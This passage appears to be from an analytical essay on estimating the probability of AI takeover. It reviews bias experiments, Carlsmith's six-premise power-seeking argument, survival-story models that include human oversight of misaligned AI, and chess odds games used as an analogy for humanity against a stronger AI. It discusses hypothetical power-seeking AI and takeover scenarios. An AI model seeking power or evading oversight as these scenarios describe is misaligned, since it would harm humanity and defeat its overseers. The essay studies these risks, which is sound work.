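*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) surveys the experiments that followed this line of research. In one from 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something specific, such as commit suicide. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but they thought it more likely after explaining it. Similar effects appear in predictions about elections, sport and people's own performance. In one study of explanations for social theories, participants were still overconfident a week later.

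Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed, in Hirt and Markman's summary, that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true. On this account, they interpret the evidence in light of that assumption, find that it fits, and do not ask how well it would fit a different outcome. Readers of a takeover story have to make the same kind of assumption to follow the plot, and they may maintain it for hours.

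Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when that outcome was not the opposite of the first, as long as it seemed plausible. Their participants apparently went on to consider further possibilities without being asked. This suggests that AI 2027's second ending should reduce the bias somewhat, but only for the last part of the story, because everything up to the committee's decision is the same. A reader of both endings still assumes throughout that Agent-4 exists. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios should reduce the bias more, because they differ from the start.

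### A car that will not start

In all these experiments, people judged something to be more likely when the experimenter had mentioned it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people judge the possibilities that nobody mentions. They used a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Their tree for a car that will not start had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems".

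In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe how they asked students to think of 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to divide them among the branches of a tree of possible causes. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the six main branches removed and instructions warning that the branches shown probably did not cover everything.

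Students with the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", six times as much, but they put only about twice as much there as the first group. They instead assigned roughly 30 more failures in every 100 to the other named branches than students with the full tree did.

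The experiment worked almost as well on professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but that they too failed to correct fully for what was missing.

In a follow-up, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This result is probably the most important one for AI risk, because someone who can think of only two or three routes to a catastrophe may underestimate how likely the catastrophe is, as well as misjudge which route is likeliest.

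How the branches are divided also matters. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) reports that a problem seemed more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. So even a complete classification can mislead. For example, four of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are for deliberate killing. People dividing 100% among those five would probably give less to accidents than if the only categories were intended and unintended.

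### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler brought these findings together in 1994 in what they called support theory. Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description calls up a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability is its share of the total:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative).

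Unpacking, the theory's term for splitting a vague description into specific parts, usually increases the description's support because it either reminds people of things they had forgotten or draws their attention to things they already knew. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more likely than "death from an accident", although both describe the same event.

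Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors to judge the likely causes of a young woman's abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diseases, including appendicitis. The first group gave 50% to "none of the above". The second group gave a total of 69% to the three added diseases and "none of the above", although together these cover the same possibilities. The second group also gave gastroenteritis a probability of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

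The formula can reproduce this with made-up amounts of support. If gastroenteritis has a support of 3 and everything else has 7, gastroenteritis has a probability of 3 out of 10, or 30%. If naming more diseases raises the support for everything else to 15, the probability of gastroenteritis drops to 3 out of 18, or about 17%, though the patient has not changed.

The effect is larger when each person considers just one possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

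| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. The physicians compared a specific outcome with a vague "anything else", and gave that alternative too little probability. When there are only two outcomes, each one clearly brings the other to mind. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this case with two groups of medical students. One group put the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital at 78%, and the other put his chance of dying during it at 21%. These add up to almost exactly 100%, so the 164% can't be explained by a general tendency to exaggerate the probability of whatever one is asked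 about.

Working through scenarios can have the same effect on experts in politics. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, asked forecasters to elaborate possible futures for Japan and for Canada, where Quebec might secede. As they added detail, their probabilities rose, until those for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The exercise did the most harm to open-minded forecasters, whom Tetlock calls foxes, because they could see something plausible in almost every story. Foxes ordinarily predicted better than people with one big idea.

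Kokotajlo and colleagues did an unusual amount of detailed imagining as they drafted AI 2027 and ran tabletop exercises for it. This may have inflated their sense of how likely such futures are, though the drafts they discarded would also have kept them aware of alternatives.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Support theory implies that listing an outcome's causes should make it seem more likely. Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), found the reverse when the list gives a probability for each cause. They told 376 people that everyone has a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single type of flea spreads it, another read the names of seven types, and a third read the same seven names, each with a small probability, adding up to 58%. Everyone then marked how likely the infection was on an unnumbered line, which the researchers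 scored from 0 to 100.

The average was 56 for the single flea. It rose to 61 for the seven names, as one would expect from support theory, and fell to 48 when the names came with probabilities. In another experiment, participants read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. They thought headaches less likely when they also read that it caused them in a further 0.001% through another protein, even though this extra cause made headaches very slightly more likely. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities prompt people to think of reasons why the outcome won't happen, and that people combine the figures in a way that is closer to averaging than adding.

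Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, dispute this account. They reanalysed the original data and found that most people who saw the list of probabilities had answered close to the true total, but a small minority had given very low answers, which lowered the average. They then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had missed the 58%, and some had averaged the seven figures, which gives about 8%. Among participants who mentioned the 58%, the effect disappeared.

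If the effect comes mostly from misunderstanding, clearer information should remove it. Ingendahl and colleagues first repeated the flea experiment without adding any explanation, and found a gap of 0.70 standard deviations between people who saw one probability and people who saw seven. A pie chart reduced the gap to 0.23, and an exercise in adding up percentages beforehand reduced it to zero. But when people saw 21 ways a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system, with no stated total, a large effect remained even with a pie chart. Ingendahl and colleagues conclude that the effect is real, but that a few people who lose track of the numbers account for much of it. The vitamin case is the closest to AI risk, where nobody can state the correct total.

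### The vivid story and all the others

None of these experiments used a story about AI, so we can only guess how far a book-length scenario moves its readers from results with one-sentence stories about floods, fleas and Poland. The effect could be larger, since a long story contains more explanations and motives and takes longer to imagine. It could also be smaller, because people who read about AI risk have often heard the opposing case. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give one group the story of Sable, another a plain list of routes to takeover, a third an equally detailed story in which AI goes well, and a fourth nothing to read. They could then ask everyone how probable a takeover is, both by any route and by Sable's.

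Those two questions need separate answers because the errors affect them differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader of the Sable story puts a takeover along those lines at 5% and a takeover by any route at 6%. These estimates are consistent, but they leave only 1% for all other routes combined, much as the students left too little for the branches missing from their tree. The 5% is probably too high, and the 1% may well be too low. Now suppose a critic persuades the reader that Sable's plan would fail, and the reader cuts the 5% to almost nothing. The estimate for any takeover falls to about 1%, although the critic has said nothing about the other routes. A vivid story can therefore lead people to overestimate the overall risk while they believe the story and underestimate it after they reject the story.

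Yudkowsky has long known about the first danger. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* uses the Poland experiment to warn against futurists who pile up details. The later book's disclaimer about the Sable story is fair to the reader, but it may not help much. The people who explained a patient's suicide also knew it was hypothetical, and it still seemed more likely to them.

The second danger can make estimates of an AI catastrophe too low or too high. "AI will not cause a catastrophe" is as vague as "all other problems", and someone could unpack it too: progress stalls, training gives AIs acceptable aims, companies back off at the first serious warning, or defences like those Buterin describes hold. Listing these would presumably lower people's estimates of catastrophe, just as listing more routes to takeover would raise them. The experiments therefore do not show whether most people's estimates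 are too high or too low, but they do give reason to distrust an estimate made after unpacking only one side.

Listing dangers with a small probability beside each can also mislead readers. If an analyst gives ten mutually exclusive routes a probability of 1% each, the total is 10%, but some readers will come away with an impression nearer to 1%, so the analyst should state the total clearly. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with everything else. A reader of the Sable story could do the same by writing two more stories of about the same length, one in which a takeover happens differently and one in which no takeover happens, before estimating the probability of any of them.

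## Should the probabilities of the steps be multiplied?

An analyst can divide a scenario into steps, estimate a probability for each one, and multiply them to get the probability that all of them happen. This is correct as long as each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Critics say that in practice the method gives answers that are far too low, while its defenders say that people who refuse to divide a claim into steps don't notice how much they are assuming. Much of the argument has been about a single report.

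### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The argument about them has six premises:

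| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
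| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. For premise 3, Carlsmith expected that it would be very hard to build a system that is safe in every conceivable situation, but was unsure how hard it would be to make one safe in the situations it actually encounters. Ordinary testing should also expose many dangerous systems. For premise 5, a disaster costing a trillion dollars, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be far from the end of human control, and it might lead governments to act.

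Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. Using lower or higher values that also seemed defensible gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to about 8%. Presumably Carlsmith had also come to think at least one of the later premises was more likely.

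### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had attacked this style of reasoning some years earlier, with the example of an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of the six, and his chance of getting through the other two was 74% on prediction markets, compared with 25% on Silver's figures.

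Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, but the name covers three separate errors:

1. People do not update enough on the earlier stages. If Trump has won for months, then many of the reasons for expecting him to lose next month were wrong. This is hard to allow for in advance, even for someone who knows the rule, because imagining a surprise changes a person's beliefs less than living through it does.
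2. People treat optional stages as necessary, and so leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome.
3. People avoid extreme probabilities. To get 74% for Trump's last two stages, a forecaster needs something like 90% and 80%, which would have sounded overconfident. Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage can bring the probability of anything at all down to 11% by listing ten stages.

Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a probability of 2% do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's post offers little evidence that people who multiply stages usually end up too low. A Good Judgment Project participant quoted in the discussion below the post recalled that the forecasting tournament's top forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that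 each figure in it was already conditional on the earlier ones, and he reasonably wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is not itself an error, so a critic who calls an estimate fallacious has to show which of the three errors it contains.

### Did Carlsmith make these errors?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares points out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, which made Soares suspect that the multi-step format had produced much of the answer.

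Carlsmith anticipated the objection and included an appendix with only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but this is weak reassurance because Carlsmith chose them to be consistent with the original six.

Soares's own figures are a better test. In the three-premise version, Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares then filled in the six-premise version off the cuff and got 69%. The extra premises lowered the estimate even though Soares was on guard against the effect, but only by 8 percentage points. Carlsmith and Soares were still more than 60 points apart when they used the same six premises. The format may have lowered Carlsmith's estimate somewhat, but most of the gap comes from what the two believe about AI. Carlsmith gave a similar explanation in the same exchange, saying that he doubted many of the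 claims that Soares put above 90% and that the doubts added up.

The error of treating optional stages as necessary is easier to assess, because Carlsmith admits to a version of it. A catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares wanted to add more. But almost any story in which AI takes over includes premises 4 to 6, so an unlisted route can differ from the listed one in only a few ways. Carlsmith did not think that such routes made up close to half of the risk. If that is right, including them would less than double the estimate.

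The failure to update is the hardest of the three to detect, because a probability of 40% looks the same whether or not the person who gave it really imagined the earlier premises coming true. Other people's estimates give some indirect evidence. Twelve reviewers commented on the report, and most gave their own probability for each premise. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The six premises form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for the other. For instance, reviewers who expected alignment to be hard were also more likely to expect a trillion-dollar disaster to grow into a complete loss of control. Much of this pattern could be due to chance, because there were so few reviewers and many pairs share a premise.

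If the pattern is real, it matters to anyone who is unsure which reviewer to believe. Nine of the twelve gave a figure for every premise. If we average the nine figures for each premise and multiply the six averages, we get 5.6%. If we multiply each reviewer's own figures first and then average the nine totals, we get 11.2%. The second calculation is correct for someone who thinks the nine are equally likely to be right. Each premise that comes true is evidence in favor of the more pessimistic reviewers, so their figures should get more weight at the next premise. At premise 5, the weighted average is 74%, while the plain average is 53%.

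The nine are probably not equally reliable, and two of them account for almost three-quarters of the 11.2%. The calculation also doesn't show whether the premises are connected in the world. Carlsmith doubted that they all were, because he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. The connection may be only that some people are right about AI in general and others are wrong, but that is enough to make multiplying the averages a mistake.

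### Assumptions that stay out of sight

Carlsmith replies that the alternative has faults too. An argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true. This can lead to the conjunction fallacy, and listing the parts is the natural remedy. Carlsmith also says that a bias in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better.

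In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The probabilities should be multiplied in that case. Carlsmith thinks that every argument has some true degree of conjunctiveness, and that the skill lies in dividing it into steps that reveal exactly that degree. If several steps share a common cause, that cause should itself be a premise. If Trump's chances at every stage depended mainly on whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, forecasters should have asked about that first. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others are not, but thought that Carlsmith had put the conjunctions on the wrong side.

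This reply seems right as a defence of dividing claims into steps, but it gives no rule for finding the right division. A partial check is to divide the same claim in two ways and compare the overall probabilities. If they differ, at least one set of figures is wrong. The check is useful only if the estimator has not already adjusted one set to match the other.

### When survival is the long list

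Soares proposed a different check, which is to list conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of reasons why humanity might be fine, and got about 95%, but any one of those reasons is enough for survival, so it is the same calculation turned around. In Soares's example, humanity reaches 2070 alive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be properly uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. An equally modest person could therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or at 77.5%, depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires every item on the list.

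Carlsmith answered that the whole argument depends on the word "needs". Humanity would have some chance with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. The argument treats optional stages as necessary, which in this case exaggerates the danger.

Soares made the case at greater length in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. It describes about fifteen things that have to go right. There must be a way to use early AI to keep the world safe, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem and do much of their work before they have a real system to study. The organisation must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and it must not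 leak its technology. Soares calls ruin "disjunctive" because any one of these failures could cause it.

The list has no numbers, but it shows how the fallacy can work in reverse, making survival look too unlikely. A reader who generously gave each of fifteen conditions an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put humanity's chance of survival at 3.5%. Soares anticipates this problem and grants that some conditions can substitute for others and that they are correlated, so the true chance of survival is higher than the product. He adds that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. As evidence on competence, he cites the American government's response to COVID, which included a ban on private testing.

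This candid answer makes the long list much less important. If competence decides most of the fifteen items together, the argument has roughly one premise, and someone who thinks governments and companies would handle AI better than they handled COVID can reject most of the list at once. The commenter titotal pointed out that the post also relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. This is an example of a short argument concealing an assumption, as Carlsmith warned.

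A list of routes to disaster can inflate an estimate in the same way. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 1%. If an analyst is reluctant to write down anything so small and gives each 3%, the total rises from 20% to 60%. Support theory predicts similar inflation even without that reluctance. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives an example that uses years instead of routes. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% is a sensible guess for humanity's chance of surviving AI that year. Making the same guess for each of a hundred years implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the whole period.

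So we can't infer the probability from the number of items on a list. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects instead to the Carlsmith report's framing. The report asks how a catastrophe might happen, when it could have asked how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. By that standard, a future in which nothing has gone wrong by 2070 counts as a success under the report's question, even if the danger is as great as ever. A critic quoted in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* makes the related point that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none, which is a lot of confidence. That is true, but it is an objection only if safety needs as much explaining as disaster does.

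### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, argue that it does. They start from two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of the premises must fail, and they describe four ways for this to happen, which they call survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
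- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. A catastrophe gets through only if the holes line up, so

P(catastrophe) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

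They then try out several sets of figures. Each of the first four columns gives the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
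| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four safeguards is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's total risk is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because they find serious difficulties with every story. A ban, for example, would need the agreement of countries that each stand to gain from breaking it. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%.

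The approach shifts the burden of proof, since a sceptic now has to explain how humanity survives, not just find flaws in stories of disaster. However, it is still open to the multiple-stage fallacy. Catastrophe requires all four survival stories to fail, so a person who gives each survival story an even chance puts the probability of catastrophe near 6% without having thought about any of them.

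The method can also err in the opposite direction. Leonard Dung, a philosopher, argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For example, many superhuman AIs, most of them misaligned and beyond human control, might keep one another from taking over. This is not a plateau or alignment, and it's at best an odd case of oversight. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimate of catastrophe too high. Dung says adding a fifth story called "any other way" would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. He therefore treats the result as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they leave out ways to be destroyed. He recommends using both, and treating a lower bound above the upper one as a sign of error.

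Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, even though Carlsmith's argument stops at 2070 and survival stories cover a few thousand years. Nobody can consistently accept the first as a lower bound on the risk and the second as an upper bound. But each figure is a bound only if the probabilities used to calculate it are right. If Carlsmith's premises are less likely than he thinks, the risk could be below 10%.

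In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound and that a world of many AIs could be added as a fifth story, but they doubt that the estimate is much too high. Someone estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party might consider illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on it.

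The comparison is not very reassuring, because people can list the reasons for missing a party from having seen many guests miss them, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Even the experienced mechanics neglected the causes missing from their fault tree. Still, a missing story has to be quite likely to change the total much. To halve the estimate, it would have to save humanity in half of the futures where all four of the others had failed.

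The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same structure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reached a much lower figure. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds the dangerous kind of AI, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut it down, and 20% that it could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is 2.6%. He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and says he conditioned each figure on the failure of the earlier ones.

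Harms replies that saying so is not enough, and the two 70% figures do look suspicious. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so he should also have less hope for better methods. If those fail too, he will have been wrong twice, and might reasonably have less faith in a timely shutdown. Lowering the second 70% and the 60% to 40% each would triple the total, to 7.8%. Whether he should lower them that much depends on how similar the methods are.

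### The same beliefs, two totals

An extreme case shows the size of this effect. Someone who gives the pessimist and the strong optimist of Cappelen and colleagues an even chance of being right will put any one survival story, considered by itself, at 50%, halfway between 10% and 90%. Multiplying four failures at 50% gives 6.25%, the same as the moderate optimist's result.

But the undecided person does not hold the moderate optimist's beliefs. Take 20,000 possible futures, half of them as the pessimist describes and half as the strong optimist does, and count how many are left as each safeguard fails:

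| | Pessimist's futures | Optimist's futures | Total left | Chance of this failure, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | |
| Technical plateau fails | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Cultural plateau fails | 8,100 | 100 | 8,200 | 82% |
| Alignment fails | 7,290 | 10 | 7,300 | 89% |
| Oversight fails | 6,561 | 1 | 6,562 | 90% |

Catastrophe happens in 6,562 of the 20,000 futures, or 33%, which is more than five times the first answer. The person's beliefs are the same in both calculations. The first used 50% at every stage, even after earlier failures, while in the second a single failure made the pessimist nine times as likely to be right as the optimist. If the 50% had come from four unrelated uncertainties, like four coin tosses, 6.25% would have been correct. A figure of 50% looks the same in either case, so anyone who makes an estimate in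 stages should say what they are unsure about.

If humanity instead survives only when all four safeguards work, treating them as independent gives a 6.25% chance of survival, and so a 94% chance of catastrophe. Counting the futures gives a 33% chance of survival, because the table is the same with the optimist and the pessimist exchanged, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 67%. Conditioning properly therefore raises the low estimate of catastrophe and lowers the high one. The remaining gap, between 33% and 67%, comes from a factual question, which is whether one working safeguard is enough to save humanity or all four have to work.

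## What do chess and other games show about losing to a stronger player?

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to judge at some point whether people could defeat a hostile AI once it acted. One popular argument tries to settle this without describing the AI's plan at all. It compares humanity to a beginner who sits down to play chess against a champion:

1. In a game too complicated for perfect play, a weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's moves.
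2. The weaker player can still predict the result.
3. An AI far more capable than people would be to humanity what the champion is to the beginner.
4. People should therefore expect to lose a conflict with such an AI, even if nobody can say how it would win.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal attributes a version of this argument to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles saw little point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". To test the comparison, titotal played odds games, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing.

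### Sure of the winner, unsure of the moves

Almost by definition, a player cannot predict every move of a stronger player. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided, although they knew that it would try to win. The principle applies to predictions that arrive in time to be useful. A reader correctly objects that a patient person could work through the program's calculations on paper, but reaching even the first move would take far longer than a lifetime.

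As people grow more confident of a player's strength, they become more sure of the outcome and less sure of the player's next move. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

Suppose that before each of a chess champion's moves, a beginner writes down how likely each legal move seems. Then a machine takes the champion's place and picks each move at random using the beginner's probabilities. The beginner's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet the beginner should expect to lose to the champion and has a fair chance against the machine. This is because a strange move by the champion probably means the beginner has overlooked something, while a strange move by the machine is probably a bad move.

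The beginner has good reason to expect to lose, because the champion wants to win and has a long record of winning, and the beginner has agreed to play. The prediction would be weaker if the champion were letting the beginner win or if the opponent were a stranger who only claimed to be a champion, and it wouldn't apply if the beginner refused to play.

The comparison with games needs further argument before it applies to advanced AI. People disagree about what such an AI would want, no AI has a record of defeating humanity, and people could still decide not to build one. The comparison therefore supports only a conditional claim. If an AI far more capable than people wanted something incompatible with our survival, and a contest began on roughly even terms, not knowing what moves it would make would give us no reason to expect to win. It is a separate question whether the danger is less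 likely because we don't know how an AI could defeat us.

### One chance in 1.3 million

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which also give a forecast for any pair of players:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Someone rated 400 points below an opponent can expect 1 point from 11 games, and each further 400 points divides the score by roughly ten.

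An online calculator put titotal at about 1100, a casual player's rating. The engine Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, which is 2,449 points higher. Dividing that difference by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million, so titotal's expected score is about 1 point in 1.3 million games. At eight games a day, those games would take nearly 450 years.

The figure is an extrapolation, because the formula is crude for very large gaps, and titotal thinks the true chance is probably lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. For a game against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, the formula gives 1 in 24,000, but titotal jokes that the result would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When the chances are this small, rare accidents outside the game can matter more than skill. A contest between people and an AI would presumably have many more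 such accidents than a chess game.

An engine can achieve this dominance without being better than people at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. Somebody who has just learned the rules can see that it is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search nears the point where the rules end the game for lack of progress. Yet its rating is over 800 points above the highest any human has reached. The post concludes that an AI could likewise have obvious gaps in its abilities and still win a fight for control of the future. This seems right as long as people cannot make the outcome depend on one of those gaps.

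### Starting without a queen

Elo ratings describe games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A newly built AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity, so titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces.

Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won two and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw. Titotal's first win came about 30 games later, a win rate for titotal of about 2%. When only a knight was missing, Stockfish won every time. By titotal's estimate, an extra queen let an amateur play like someone rated about 3900.

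The method was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, titotal began the queen games with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. Exchanging all the knights and bishops makes it 27 to 18, or 50% more, and leaves Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

An extra rook helped titotal much less than two extra bishops, though it is nominally worth only one point less. A rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. Reserves that people could not use in time would have the same weakness.

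These samples are small. A player whose true win rate was 20% would win exactly two out of four games about 15% of the time, so the bishop result shows little. The queen result is clearer and matters most for Miles's argument. If superior intelligence alone made victory certain, Stockfish would have beaten an amateur even without its queen.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent because its developers optimise it for games that start even. Since late 2023, volunteers have been adapting another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. Its ordinary neural networks were bad at this too. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they played worse as more pieces were removed, and that without their bishops they played as if the bishops were still on the board.

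The volunteers therefore trained special networks. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on home computers, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The volunteer Kolby Mcgowan says in a discussion with Kaufman that a Leela network plays these games a piece down against a network that imitates people, and the two never swap colours. The new network thus learns to play at odds for one side and like a human for the other, and can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

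An early version played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights. It won 14 of them, as Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports. The best earlier result by an engine was Komodo's, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters. The main results since then are these:

| Date | Missing piece | Opponents | Time for each human | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
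|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13, 2, 1 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

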